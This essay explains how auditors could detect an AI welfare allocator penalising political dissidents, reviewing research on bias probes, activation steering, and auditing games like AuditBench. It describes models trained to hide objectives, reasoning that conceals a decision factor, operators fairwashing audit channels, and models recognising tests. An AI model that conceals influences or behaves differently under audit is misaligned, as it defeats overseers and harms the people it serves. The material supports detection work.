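Lukk wrote 75 appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education, based on 1.3 million real fundraising campaigns. Pairing each appeal with names that signalled four racial groups and two genders produced 600 versions. The models rated single appeals, ranked groups of them, or divided $10,000 among the people in a group. The appeals in a group differed only in the names in the obvious comparisons, while in the disguised ones each person also had a different story.

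When the models divided the money, the racial gap was $36 in the obvious comparisons and $121 in the disguised ones. If four people share the fund, $121 is about 5% of an equal share. The direction of the bias also depended on the task. The models favoured minority applicants when they rated appeals one at a time, but ranked some minority groups lower when they compared appeals side by side.

A person's stated reason for needing help mattered roughly ten times as much as race on most measures. Models gave less to people who had lost a job through drinking than to people who had been laid off. If the dissidents in an audit have slightly less sympathetic stories, the auditor could easily mistake this effect for political bias.

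A disguised comparison needs a way to separate the political signal from the story. The auditor can rotate the signals so that each one is attached to every story equally often. With three stories and three signals, this takes three groups:

| | Grandmother with dementia | Man with a broken hip | Woman recovering from surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Critic | Supporter | Neutral |
| Group 2 | Supporter | Neutral | Critic |
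| Group 3 | Neutral | Critic | Supporter |

The allocator divides 30 hours of care among the three people in each group. It will probably give the grandmother the most hours every time, but she is a critic in one group, a supporter in another and neutral in the third. If critics receive fewer hours than supporters across the three groups, differences in need cannot explain the gap. No single group looks like a test of politics, because the three people obviously need different things.

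### How the format of the probe affects the verdict

Lukk suggests that models recognise the obvious comparisons as tests of bias and behave well. A simpler explanation is that identical requests deserve identical amounts. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (September 2026), Vohra and Ravikiran gave five newer models groups of applications that differed only in a name, or only in a trivial detail such as a hobby. The models ranked the applicants equally in every group. They also usually described both kinds of group as tests of bias, so the experiment could not show which explanation was right. Either way, equal treatment of otherwise identical applications is weak evidence that an allocator treats dissidents fairly when their cases differ from other applicants' cases.

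The paper mainly tested whether Lukk's reversal between rating and ranking also occurred in hiring, lending and medical triage. The reversal did not appear in 40,726 requests. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a racial or gender bias that survived correction for multiple testing. In hiring, the researchers could rule out a ranking penalty as large as the one Lukk had reported, but in lending and triage their test was not sensitive enough to do so.

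An applicant's place on the list did matter. Being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect on ranking was 0.049. The difference between those two effects could be due to chance, so the result supports the claim that list order matters about as much as demographic bias, but not that it matters more. An auditor who always listed the dissident second could mistake the effect of list order for a political penalty.

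Vohra and Ravikiran also caught an error in their own test. When they reworded the instructions, the models seemed to penalise Black applicants by 0.32, but the Black and White names in that part of the test had been attached to different applications. When they compared the same applications, the penalty fell to 0.01. Checking which cases each group received, before looking at the outcomes, would catch this kind of mistake.

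Two other controls from the paper would suit an audit of political conditioning. In a placebo probe, the auditor splits people with the same political signal into two arbitrary groups to see how often her method raises a false alarm. In a planted probe, she adds a known penalty to a set of results and checks that her analysis finds it. Vohra and Ravikiran recovered 0.48 of a planted disparity of 0.50, but could not reliably distinguish planted disparities of 0.05 and 0.10 from zero. An auditor who runs this check and finds no penalty in the real results can state the smallest penalty she has ruled out.

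The probe should also match the allocator's normal work. If the allocator decides each family's request separately, asking it to rank five families at once tests a task it never performs.

### Users who get fewer answers because of their politics

Some studies from 2026 varied the user's politics directly. They show that current systems can answer one side more often than the other, but none measured provision, because the users were asking for opinions.

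Timoneda ran 7,500 conversations with six AI systems. A scripted user revealed a randomly assigned position through small talk, asked a political question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Two language models classified each answer, and a person checked a sample. On Catalan independence, Timoneda classed xAI's Grok 4.3 as a "selective abstainer", meaning that it withheld its own view from most users but shared it with some, depending on their politics. The views it gave leaned towards keeping Catalonia in Spain, whichever side the user was on. On abortion, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and about 3% of its answers to everyone else.

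Declining to give an opinion on secession may well be sensible, and the people who got no opinion lost little. The case matters for an audit because no single conversation would reveal the pattern. Each user sees a polite refusal, much like the household's letter about capacity, and cannot know that somebody with the opposite view got an answer.

An auditor of provision should also count each failed request as an outcome, because discarding failures could hide a political penalty. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) gave language models invented biographies of users and then asked survey questions. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 17.9% of the prompts at the first attempt. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite produced usable ratings for only 59%, and it failed more often when the biography was conservative. The paper left Gemini out of its analysis of biographies for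 that reason, which was reasonable because the study concerned the content of the answers.

These patterns may change between model versions. Timoneda compared two releases of Grok and found that the newer one had stopped adapting its answers on abortion to liberal users but still adapted them to conservatives. Vohra and Ravikiran cite a 2026 study by Gao and colleagues in which the direction of bias reversed between older and newer models. An auditor therefore has to repeat her probes whenever the version code in the decision log changes.

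### What a political questionnaire measures

An operator might propose the simpler test of giving the allocator a standard political questionnaire and publishing its moderate score. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) found that such questionnaires partly measure deference to whoever the model assumes is asking.

The two researchers collected 30,990 answers from six models. On 500 questions that divide Americans by party, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats 70–77% of the time when the models had no information about the questioner. That share fell by 28 to 62 percentage points when the questioner claimed to be a conservative Republican. It rose by only 10 to 17 points for a questioner who claimed to be a progressive Democrat, though it had less room to rise.

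The models apparently already assumed that the questioner leaned left. When the researchers asked them to describe the likely questioner, 94% of the answers mentioned a researcher, a pollster or an academic. On the most divisive questions, the models picked the Democratic answer as the one this person wanted 75% of the time. These descriptions may not reflect how the models produced their answers, but they fit the way the answers changed and suggest that a questionnaire with no stated questioner is not neutral for the model.

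A moderate score therefore doesn't show that a model has no political leanings, and even a model without any could treat critics worse because of an instruction from the operator. The results also help explain why the neutral version of a probe should include some ordinary information about the person, like the flower show. Without any, the model may make its own assumption about them.

### When the allocator already knows everyone

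Invented job applicants are plausible because employers receive applications from strangers. But an AI allocator that already houses and pays everyone would probably detect that an invented applicant had no birth record or electricity meter. Auditors may therefore be unable to test it by submitting matched cases through the public route.

The auditor could instead replay real decisions. She takes the family's request from the decision log, changes only the record of the rally, and runs both versions through a copy of the committed model. This requires no invented people and doesn't take any carers' time. However, the copy may not behave like the system that serves the public, and changing a single field may not account for every effect of the rally. If the allocator lowered the mother's "reliability score" in April because of her speech in March, deleting the speech but keeping the score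 would leave the penalty in both versions. The auditor would also have to restore the score to its earlier value.

A court could also order civil registries to create a few thousand artificial people with complete histories. These people would need years of ordinary payments, repairs and appointments before an auditor could use them in a probe, and the operator must not learn who they are. An allocator that monitors heating might still detect that nobody in the flat ever turns it on. For any probe through the public route, the auditor has to cancel the request before a carer sets out, or a real family will lose care. Such probes can therefore test decisions and delays but not whether the carer arrives on time. The auditor would also need legal permission, since submitting false claims for benefits is normally a crime.

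### Asking real people to dissent

The auditor could avoid most of these obstacles by using real volunteers. She could recruit pairs of similar households, choose one of each pair at random, and ask its members to criticise the government in public. But if the allocator does punish dissent, she would detect it by causing volunteers to be punished.

The studies of language models described above avoid this problem because all their applicants and users were invented. A volunteer who speaks at a rally can't withdraw from the experiment afterwards, because the newspaper report and the allocator's record of it will remain. The mother could consent for herself, but a grandmother with dementia could not, and the grandmother would be the one to lose her carer. Paying volunteers would make matters worse, since people with the least to spare are the most likely to accept. The auditor could set up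 a fund, outside the allocator's control, to replace any provision they lost, but the fund may not be able to hire a carer if the allocator schedules all of them.

Asking volunteers to attend a pro-government rally would be safer. This could show whether the allocator rewards loyalty, but an allocator that only punishes critics would pass. Some volunteers would also be expressing support they don't feel.

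In a more defensible design, the auditor recruits people who have already decided to speak out and randomises only the date. Suppose 200 people agree, and the auditor asks 100 of them to speak in spring and the rest to wait until autumn. If each person makes one request a month, each group makes 600 requests in the six months between. At the normal refusal rate of 2%, the allocator would refuse about 12 requests in each group. If it refused 3% of requests from those who had spoken, they would receive about 18 refusals, and the difference could easily be due to chance. If it refused 10%, they would receive about 60, and the auditor would almost certainly notice. Even this design has a political downside, because it asks 100 critics to stay silent for half a year, which would be hard to justify if there were an election in the summer.

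Auditors can use cases of mistaken identity to make a comparison without exposing anyone to new risk. Sometimes an official will attach a newspaper report about a rally to the record of the wrong Maria Silva, who wasn't there. If her provision falls when the false record appears and rises again when someone corrects it, her own politics cannot be the cause. Such errors may be too rare for a statistical test, but an auditor with access to the log could search for corrected records and check what happened to each person between the error and the correction.

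## Examining the model's stated reasons and internal features

A matched probe can show that politics changed a decision, but not how. An auditor with a copy of the allocator's model can investigate further by examining the reasoning the model writes before it decides and the numbers it computes along the way.

In the household's case, the written reasoning might be that the district has few carers on Saturdays and that the grandmother already gets help on weekdays. Both statements could be true, and the rally could still have changed the decision.

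### Factors missing from the stated reasons

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built an automated search for factors that change a model's decisions but rarely appear in its reasoning. It has four steps:

1. A language model reads 30 sample cases and suggests factors that might matter, such as religion or writing style.
2. For each factor, a language model writes two versions of many cases, one with the factor and one without. Another model discards any factor whose versions also differ in other relevant ways.
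3. The model under test decides both versions. McNemar's test, with a Bonferroni correction, shows whether the factor changes decisions.
4. Another model reads the reasoning in the pairs where the decision changed. If it cites the factor in no more than 30% of them, the search reports an unmentioned influence.

The second step removed 42% of the suggested factors. For example, the longer versions of a résumé also listed more achievements, so preferring them could have been reasonable.

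The researchers tested seven models from 2025 on hiring, loans and university admissions. In hiring, five models favoured women and five favoured applicants with names associated with Black Americans, mostly by 3 to 5 percentage points. The search also found influences few people would have thought to test. For instance, two models approved more loans when the application was written in formal language.

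Two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 refused one, citing a high debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other, reasoning that good credit outweighed the same ratio. Across 2,500 applications, belonging to a minority religion raised the approval rate by 3.7 percentage points, but the model's reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. An auditor can look for the same pattern in an allocator's reasoning on matched cases. If the allocator describes two available carers as "too few" for a critic and "sufficient" for a supporter, capacity does not explain the difference.

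To test the search, Arcuschin and colleagues secretly instructed a model to favour or disfavour certain applicants. The search found 34 of the 40 planted biases. The whole project cost about $5,000 in model fees, or $97 for each bias it reported, which an outside auditor could probably afford.

However, the search tests only factors that someone has suggested, so the auditor should add politics to the list herself. It can also miss political conditioning when the model cites a proxy, such as a family's "frequent weekend absences", which might really refer to rallies. The search also drops any factor that the model often mentions in its reasoning, even if only to dismiss it. Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, sometimes described an applicant's background as irrelevant to the loan. The background could still have affected the decision, so an auditor of political conditioning should keep every factor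 that changes decisions, whether or not the model mentions it.

### Instructing a model to hide a political influence

Arcuschin and colleagues also ran a small political test on GPT-3.5-turbo, now a very old model. They asked it to agree or disagree with statements from the Political Compass questionnaire while answering as a Democrat, a Republican or a radical version of either. When simply told to take on a role, it mentioned the assigned identity in its reasoning in 18% to 89% of the relevant cases, depending on the role. The researchers then told it never to mention the identity and to appear neutral. It stopped mentioning the identity in all four roles, but answering as a Republican still raised its rate of agreement by 23.4 points, and answering as a Democrat raised it by 14.5.

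Oddly, both parties raised agreement. Playing any role may have made the model more agreeable, and the test had no neutral role, such as a gardener, to rule this out. The politics also belonged to the character the model was playing, not to a person it was judging. The test is therefore poor evidence about how models treat dissidents, but it shows that a short instruction can remove an influence from the written reasoning without removing it from the answers.

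An operator could add an instruction to an allocator's prompt telling it to hide political conditioning, so the auditor should read the prompt before the model's reasoning. If the model learned to hide the conditioning in training, the prompt will contain no sign of it, and she will have to examine the model's internal computations.

### Activations, probes and autoencoders

A language model splits text into short pieces and represents each piece as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it revises in a series of layers before choosing the next word. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta whose weights anyone can download, has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers for each piece.

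A linear probe is a formula that predicts a property of a text from the model's activations. It multiplies each number in an activation by a weight and adds the results to get a score. For an activation with only two numbers, 5 and 10, and weights of 0.6 and 0.8, the score would be 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 11. The auditor uses texts she has already labelled to choose weights that give high scores to, for example, political criticism, and then tests the probe on other texts. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the score measures how far an activation lies along it.

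*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe by Bürger and colleagues that separated true statements from false ones. The information was easiest to extract in the early to middle layers. A model can therefore give a wrong answer even when its activations contain the information needed for the right one.

Unlike a probe, which detects only what the auditor trains it to detect, a sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network that learns a large dictionary of patterns, called features, and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. The auditor then names each feature after reading the texts that trigger it most strongly. The mother's request for a Saturday carer might trigger features named "dementia", "weekends" and "protest".

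### Reading politics from the activations

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, tested whether probes could detect political views. They asked three small open models to write a statement as each of 552 American politicians and recorded the activations. They trained probes on the activations for half of the politicians, then used the probes to predict where the other half fell on a standard liberal-to-conservative scale based on voting records.

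The best probe for each model had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the true positions, where 1 is a perfect ordering. When the researchers shuffled the positions among politicians, the correlation was about 0.15. More flexible, non-linear probes did little or no better.

The accuracy is limited evidence of a general political direction, because the two American parties barely overlap on this scale and a probe that had learned only each politician's party would score about 0.87. The politicians are also famous, so the training data probably included information about their voting records. The same probes, without retraining, ranked 400 news outlets from left to right with correlations of 0.72 to 0.80, which is better evidence of a general direction.

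Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, started from what people wrote, which is closer to an allocator's situation, using 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. When asked for the author's party, Llama 3.1 8B was right 64.4% of the time. A probe on the model's layer 18 activations did much better, scoring a randomly chosen Republican tweet above a randomly chosen Democratic one about 94% of the time. The two percentages measure different things, and many of the tweets had no political content. But even if a model guesses people's politics poorly, an auditor shouldn't conclude that it holds no information about their politics.

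Neutral answers don't rule out partisan structure inside the model either. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) applied the same probe to Llama before and after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and concluded that this training left the partisan structure intact.

A request for a carer would usually contain much weaker political clues than a politician's writing. Left and right are also the wrong labels for an allocator, since a dissident may be on either side. Hu, Yang and colleagues warn in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* that describing political opinion on a single axis can mix up different concepts. An auditor would need a probe for opposition to the allocator or the government, trained on examples from her own country. Nourji (2026) has started to extend the American work by looking for similar representations of the European Parliament.

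### Encoding and use

A probe shows that a model encodes a person's politics, but not that its decisions depend on them. If the mother writes that she is speaking at a rally, any competent model will represent that fact, just as a caseworker reading her letter would know it. An honest model might still ignore it when deciding her case. Zhang (2025) says in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* that it remains unclear how political directions contribute to a model's decisions.

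To find out, the auditor has to change the feature and see whether provision changes:

1. She finds the feature using matched requests that differ only in politics. If she used ordinary requests from dissidents and others, the probe might learn differences in need as well.
2. She suppresses it. In the two-number example, she subtracts 11 × (0.6, 0.8) from (5, 10), which leaves (−1.6, 1.2). The probe's score is now zero, and everything at right angles to the political direction is unchanged.
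3. She amplifies it, by adding more of the same direction. Adding 2 × (0.6, 0.8) to the original activation raises the score from 11 to 13.
4. She reruns the allocator's decisions after each change and counts refusals, hours of care and demands for documents. She should measure these and not just the tone of the reply, because a polite letter can still be a refusal.
5. She repeats the test with random directions, making changes of the same size.

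The fifth step checks that an apparent political effect isn't just general damage, since almost any large change to the activations could alter the model's decisions. The random change used for comparison must be as large as the change being tested. An activation with 4,096 numbers typically extends only about 1/64 of its length along a random direction, so removing only that part would barely disturb the model and would make the test too easy to pass.

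The following table continues the hypothetical example of 1,000 matched pairs, in which the allocator refused 240 dissidents and 218 others.

| Change to the model | Dissidents refused | Others refused | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 240 | 218 | 2.2 points |
| Political feature suppressed | 221 | 218 | 0.3 points |
| Random changes of equal size (average of 100) | 241 | 219 | 2.2 points |
| Political feature amplified | 263 | 244 | 1.9 points |

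Suppressing the political feature removes most of the gap, and the random changes don't. If none of the 100 random changes reduces the gap as much, the result is unlikely to be due to chance. Amplifying the feature makes the allocator refuse more people whose requests never mentioned politics. Together, these results would be good evidence that the model's decisions rely on the feature.

If suppressing the feature had left the gap at 2.2 points, the auditor could conclude only that this feature, in this layer, was not the cause, and would still need to explain the gap.

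### Experiments that changed political and demographic features

Kim and colleagues added their political directions to the activations while the models wrote short statements on nine issues, including immigration and gun control. Pushing in the conservative direction made the text more conservative. The correlation between the strength of the push and the rated slant was about 0.6 for Llama 2 and 0.4 for the other two models. When the push was too strong, the text became incoherent or incomplete.

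Tam made similar changes using 150 political prompts, with uneven results. The model praised a public health insurance scheme when pushed to the left and called it "a nightmare for taxpayers" when pushed to the right. But a push to the right also produced an argument against repealing Obamacare, the position of most Democrats. Some answers contained invented quotations from real politicians. Tam attributes these to the political direction, but a made-up newspaper byline also appeared when she suppressed that direction, so some of the inventions may result from disturbing a small model.

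She also tried prompts with no explicit political content. When asked where to live in the United States, the model suggested Austin and Portland after a push to the left, and Oklahoma City and Tulsa after a push to the right. Its advice on cars and home energy barely changed. An auditor should therefore test an allocator's care, housing and energy decisions separately, because a political feature might affect one kind of decision but not another.

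These experiments changed what a model wrote about politics. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, by Karvonen and Marks, is closer to provision because it measured hiring decisions about people. In simple tests, telling a model not to discriminate seemed to remove racial and gender bias. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps of up to 12% in interview rates appeared even though the model had been told not to discriminate.

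Karvonen and Marks then used a simple artificial dataset to find the directions associated with race and gender, and neutralised them as the model made its decisions. The gaps typically fell below 1% and never exceeded 2.5%, and the models remained about as capable as before. This is fairly strong evidence that the decisions relied on those directions, and it suggests that an operator could use the same method to repair a model. Nobody has shown that the method works for political opinion in welfare decisions. It also requires access to the activations, which companies generally don't give to outside users of their commercial models.

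### How often auditors find a hidden behaviour

In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour and then ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is. In a 2025 game by Marks and colleagues, the model had learned to exploit flaws in how its developers scored it, and to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams discovered the objective.

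*AuditBench* repeats the game on a larger scale, with an AI system as the auditor. Its 56 models have 14 hidden behaviours between them, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and the researchers trained the models not to admit to their behaviours when questioned. The AI auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per investigation, and the investigation succeeded if any guess was correct.

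| What the auditor had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Continuations of raw text, with a second AI model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Messages the model wrote in the role of a user, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Answers whose opening words were fixed in advance, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Answers after a push towards "honesty" in the activations | 22.3% |

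The three best tools work without access to the model's activations, although an ordinary chat window may not offer these tools. Pushing the models toward honesty made the results worse, because the altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the auditor followed these false leads. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall. The five tools that used activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost 4 points on the models trained most thoroughly against disclosure.

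One of the hidden behaviours resembles political conditioning. Models with this behaviour gave only positive feedback to people who worked for Anthropic, the company that employs several of the researchers, and treated everyone else normally. The auditor rarely discovered this through chat alone, and none of the tools that used activations helped. But when the auditor had some of these models write the user's side of a conversation, the models wrote users who said they worked for Anthropic. The auditor then compared how the models treated employees of different companies and identified the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts.

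Most of the tools that read activations used 50 general questions about the model. If the behaviour depends on who is asking, a general question may not trigger it, which may be why those tools failed here. An auditor who already suspects political conditioning would have an easier task, because she can give the model matched requests from critics and supporters and compare the activations. The *AuditBench* success rates apply to an open-ended search and probably understate how well such tools can test a specific claim.

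On the other hand, ten guesses is generous, and Sheshadri and colleagues point out that behaviours implanted by short, narrow training may be easier to find than ones that develop gradually. The AI auditor was a small model, and a more capable one might use the same tools better.

### Features that are missed, split or mislabelled

A model may not represent politics as a single feature. The line Tam drew between the average Republican and average Democratic activations separated the two parties' tweets much less well than her trained probe did. She takes this as a sign that partisanship occupies several dimensions. When she suppressed the main direction, some answers still leaned left or right, perhaps because later layers rebuilt the signal from what remained. An allocator could likewise still penalise dissidents after an auditor suppressed the best political feature they could find.

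Autoencoders can split a concept into several features. Tam's autoencoder had 32,768 features and could use 64 of them to represent each activation. Among the ten features that mattered most for telling the parties apart, one responded to Republican attacks on the administration and another to Democratic messages about voting rights. An allocator's model might have separate features for petitions, strikes and housing protests. The auditor should suppress these features together as well as one at a time, as with overlapping inputs.

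A feature's label can also be wrong. Another of the ten features responded to angry, combative language from both parties. An auditor who labelled it "opposition" might accuse an allocator of punishing dissent when it was reacting to rude letters. Penalizing rudeness could also be unfair, but that is a different claim. The auditor could check the label by writing polite criticism and angry letters about a missed appointment, then seeing which trigger the feature.

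A university could do this work, though not easily. Tam's activations took up 6.6 terabytes, and her final analysis took more than 50 hours on one powerful processor, for a model far smaller than a national allocator would probably use. A finished probe is also dangerous, because anyone who can run it on people's letters can use it to look for dissidents. Kim and colleagues warn about this kind of political monitoring. The auditor should therefore guard a probe as carefully as a list of names.

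### Conditioning outside the model

Inspecting the weights is useful only if the operator uses those weights, which the version codes in the decision log can help establish. Even then, the conditioning may happen in the software around the model. An ordinary program could send requests from people on a list to a slower queue, lower their assessed need before it reaches the model, or replace an approval with a refusal afterwards, and the model's activations would show no sign of it.

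The auditor has to compare the family's original documents with what the model received, and the model's decision with the letter the family got. If either pair differs, she should ask which program or official made the change.

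## When the allocator treats auditors differently from the public

The law may require an operator to open an audit channel, a route for auditors to query the allocator that is separate from the public one. Suppose the allocator refused the family's April request for the Saturday carer when they sent it through the public route, but approves the same request when an auditor sends it through the audit channel. If the auditor never hears from the family, she will record that the allocator treated the mother fairly.

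The auditor's result is correct for the channel she tested, but it isn't evidence about the public channel unless she has a separate reason to think both channels lead to the same decisions.

### The limit of a single channel

Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues prove in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* that an auditor with one channel and a known test cannot distinguish a fair system from one that tailors its answers to pass. The auditor sees only the answers, and a set of answers that passes the test looks the same whichever system produced it. Asking more questions doesn't help, because it only measures the channel's answers more precisely.

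The result depends on four assumptions. The operator can tell which questions come from the auditor, knows what she will calculate from the answers, and can return any answers it likes. The auditor has nothing to check the answers against, such as receipts, an intact decision log or cases whose outcome she already knows. A remedy has to make at least one of these assumptions false.

The proof shows what is possible, not what operators usually do. Two routes can also differ for innocent reasons. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 2020 study of political polarisation on Facebook during which the algorithm changed without notice. Researchers also found discrepancies between TikTok's official data interface and its public one during the 2024 European elections.

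A test can lose its value even without a separate channel if the company knows what the auditor will look for. Carrier Management (2025) published a Reuters report on how Meta responded when Japanese regulators searched its public ad library for scams. According to internal documents, Meta staff ran the searches they believed the regulators were running and deleted ads that looked fraudulent. This removed some real scams but also made the search results cleaner. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that a Meta spokesperson rejected the accusation of "regulatory theatre" and said the removals reflected genuine enforcement.

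### Comparing the channel with receipts

The most direct remedy is to compare the audit channel's answers with the signed receipts that real recipients hold. Suppose the auditor has receipts for Saturday-care requests from 2,000 dissidents and 2,000 matched non-dissidents. She sends the same 4,000 requests through the audit channel, with the inputs as they stood when each request was first made.

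| Public decision, from the receipt | Answer from the audit channel | Dissidents | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | Refused | 30 | 30 |
| Refused | Approved | 50 | 10 |
| Approved | Refused | 10 | 10 |
| Approved | Approved | 1,910 | 1,950 |

The channel refuses 40 dissidents and 40 others, or 2% of each group, so an auditor who used only the channel would find no gap. The receipts show 80 refusals for dissidents and 40 for others, a gap of 2 percentage points (95% interval about 0.9 to 3.1).

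The mismatches show that the audit channel is a poor guide to the public route. Among non-dissidents, 20 requests got different answers on the two routes, ten in each direction, as one might expect from copying errors. Among dissidents, 60 requests got different answers, and in 50 of those the public route refused what the audit channel approved. McNemar's test statistic for the dissidents is (50 − 10)² / 60 ≈ 26.7, far above the usual threshold of 3.84.

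Garcia Bourrée and colleagues keep these two tests separate because a system that discriminates and an operator that conceals the discrimination call for different legal responses. They call a platform that fails the second test "manipulative", which is too strong, because an audit channel still running last year's model could produce the same table without anybody intending to deceive. The version codes in the decision log would help distinguish an outdated model from deliberate deception.

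The auditor should also recruit people when they get the receipt for their request, before they know the decision. If they come forward only after a refusal, and the allocator's answers vary by chance, some of those refusals will become approvals when she resubmits the requests. If dissidents are more likely than others to come forward after a refusal, the mismatches will tilt in the direction shown in the table even if both routes are identical.

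### Errors in the second source

If the auditor could match every receipt exactly and the allocator always gave the same answer to the same inputs, a single mismatch would prove that the two routes differ. In practice, some mismatches come from mistakes in copying or matching. Let *q* be the share of cases that would disagree for this reason alone, and γ the share in which the two routes really give different answers. The expected share of mismatches is then

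γ(1 − *q*) + (1 − γ)*q*.

If *q* is 1% and the routes are identical, the auditor can expect 20 mismatches among 2,000 dissidents. An alarm set to go off at 29 or more would then do so by chance about 3% of the time. If the routes differ for 2% of dissidents, she can expect about 59 mismatches and will almost certainly detect the difference. If they differ for only 0.5%, she can expect about 30 and has roughly a 60% chance of detecting it.

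Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested their method in a simulation with census data. The production model predicted a high income for women only 24% as often as for men, while the simulated audit channel looked fair. To link the two sources, the auditor guessed people's gender from their French first names, with 94.2% accuracy. They report that 127 cross-checks, out of a budget of 750 queries, detected the difference 70% of the time, and that about 340 detected it almost always. However, the paper's own formula, applied to its figures, gives a detection rate close to 100% for 127 cross-checks, so the exact number needed is uncertain. The simulation still supports the broader claim that an imperfect second source can be good enough.

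The auditor must not rely on the operator for her estimate of *q*. If she accepted a claim that 3% of receipts contain copying errors, she would expect 60 mismatches among the dissidents and see nothing odd in the table. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that relying on the operator for this number can make the comparison worthless. The auditor can measure copying errors herself by having two clerks enter the same receipts separately.

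Besides receipts, a care agency's rosters, a hospital's discharge records or a union's survey of its members could serve as a second source, if the operator doesn't control them. Someone should also be able to repeat the auditor's count. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) points out that most work on manipulated audits assumes the auditor is trustworthy, and proposes checking each auditor's reports against their own history in case one colludes with the platform.

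### Private knowledge about the answers

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies an auditor who holds a private set of cases with known answers. She checks whether the system's answers pass the fairness test and whether they contradict the known cases too often. If the platform knows which answers she considers plausible, it can always satisfy both checks, so a public test set offers no protection.

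Keeping the audit set private helps the auditor, but not always enough. In experiments with photographs and census records, platforms could often hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. When the task was recognising whether someone was smiling, the gap a platform could hide shrank towards zero as the audit grew to 5,000 cases. In the other three settings, platforms could still hide some of the gap however many cases the auditor used. Honest systems make more mistakes on harder tasks, so the auditor has to tolerate more disagreement before accusing a platform.

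The method has a further weakness when used to audit for political conditioning. The paper proves that the auditor cannot detect anything if her known answers already pass the fairness test, and the correct answers under a neutral rule would pass it. If the audit channel applied the published rules properly, its answers would match every correct answer she knew, while dissidents who used the public route still got less.

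The auditor therefore needs private knowledge of what people received. If a union tells her about 200 refusals without the operator's knowledge, those refusals are a better check on the channel than any number of textbook cases. Knowing the correct answer is more useful on the public route, where people can check flat payments for themselves.

### Questions the operator cannot single out

If the audit questions are known, changing very few answers can be enough to hide a gap between two groups. The minimum number of changes is roughly the gap multiplied by the number of people in the smaller group. Godinot and colleagues calculate that in an audit of 400 cases, half from each group, two changed answers can hide a gap of one percentage point.

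They propose to conceal which answers count:

1. The auditor and the operator agree on a list of cases much longer than the auditor needs.
2. The operator answers every case and commits to its answers, so that it cannot change them later.
3. The auditor retrieves the answers for a secret random sample. A cryptographic method called private information retrieval prevents the operator from learning which answers she took.

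The computing cost is small. One retrieval from a database of 128 mebibytes took about 28 milliseconds.

The auditor also includes some check cases, whose public outcome she knows from elsewhere. If the operator has changed *m* of *n* answers, and it cannot recognise the *k* check cases, the chance that at least one of them exposes a change is

1 − (1 − *m*/*n*)ᵏ.

Suppose the list has 10,000 cases, half of them dissidents, and hiding a one-point gap takes 50 changed answers. With 50 random check cases, the auditor has a 22% chance of finding a change. If the changes affect only dissidents and all 50 check cases are dissidents, her chance is 39%, and with 300 such cases it is 95%. But if dissidents make up only 0.5% of the list, as in the running example, one changed answer can hide the gap, and the auditor has only a 0.5% chance of finding that change with 50 random check cases.

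The experiments by Godinot and colleagues show the same weakness for small groups. With 50 check cases, hiding the questions raised the chance of detection from 68% to 90% on racial gaps in a criminal-justice dataset. On a dataset of social-media posts where the smaller group made up 8% of cases, the chance rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%. Even these gains may be somewhat optimistic, because the paper assumes that a provider facing hidden questions cautiously removes nearly the whole gap, while one facing known questions removes only half.

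The list also has to resemble the allocator's real work, since the operator sees all of it and could otherwise answer it differently from real requests. For audits through the public route, simpler precautions also help, such as sending requests at irregular times and giving the applicants different stories, as in the disguised comparisons of *FairFund-Bench*.

### How well models recognise tests

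So far the operator has distinguished auditors from the public, but a language model may also be able to do so by itself. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. They scored each model by how often it rated a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the commercial models, the newest one tested from each company did best. Companies have since released several stronger models, which may well do better still.

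The study measured how well models recognise tests when asked to. It did not measure whether they notice tests unprompted or behave differently as a result. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports experiments on 37 open models and finds that open models recognise tests too, but it treats the effect on behaviour as a separate question. The evidence on that question is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which saying that they were being tested had little effect on how reasoning models behaved. But it also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one model because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

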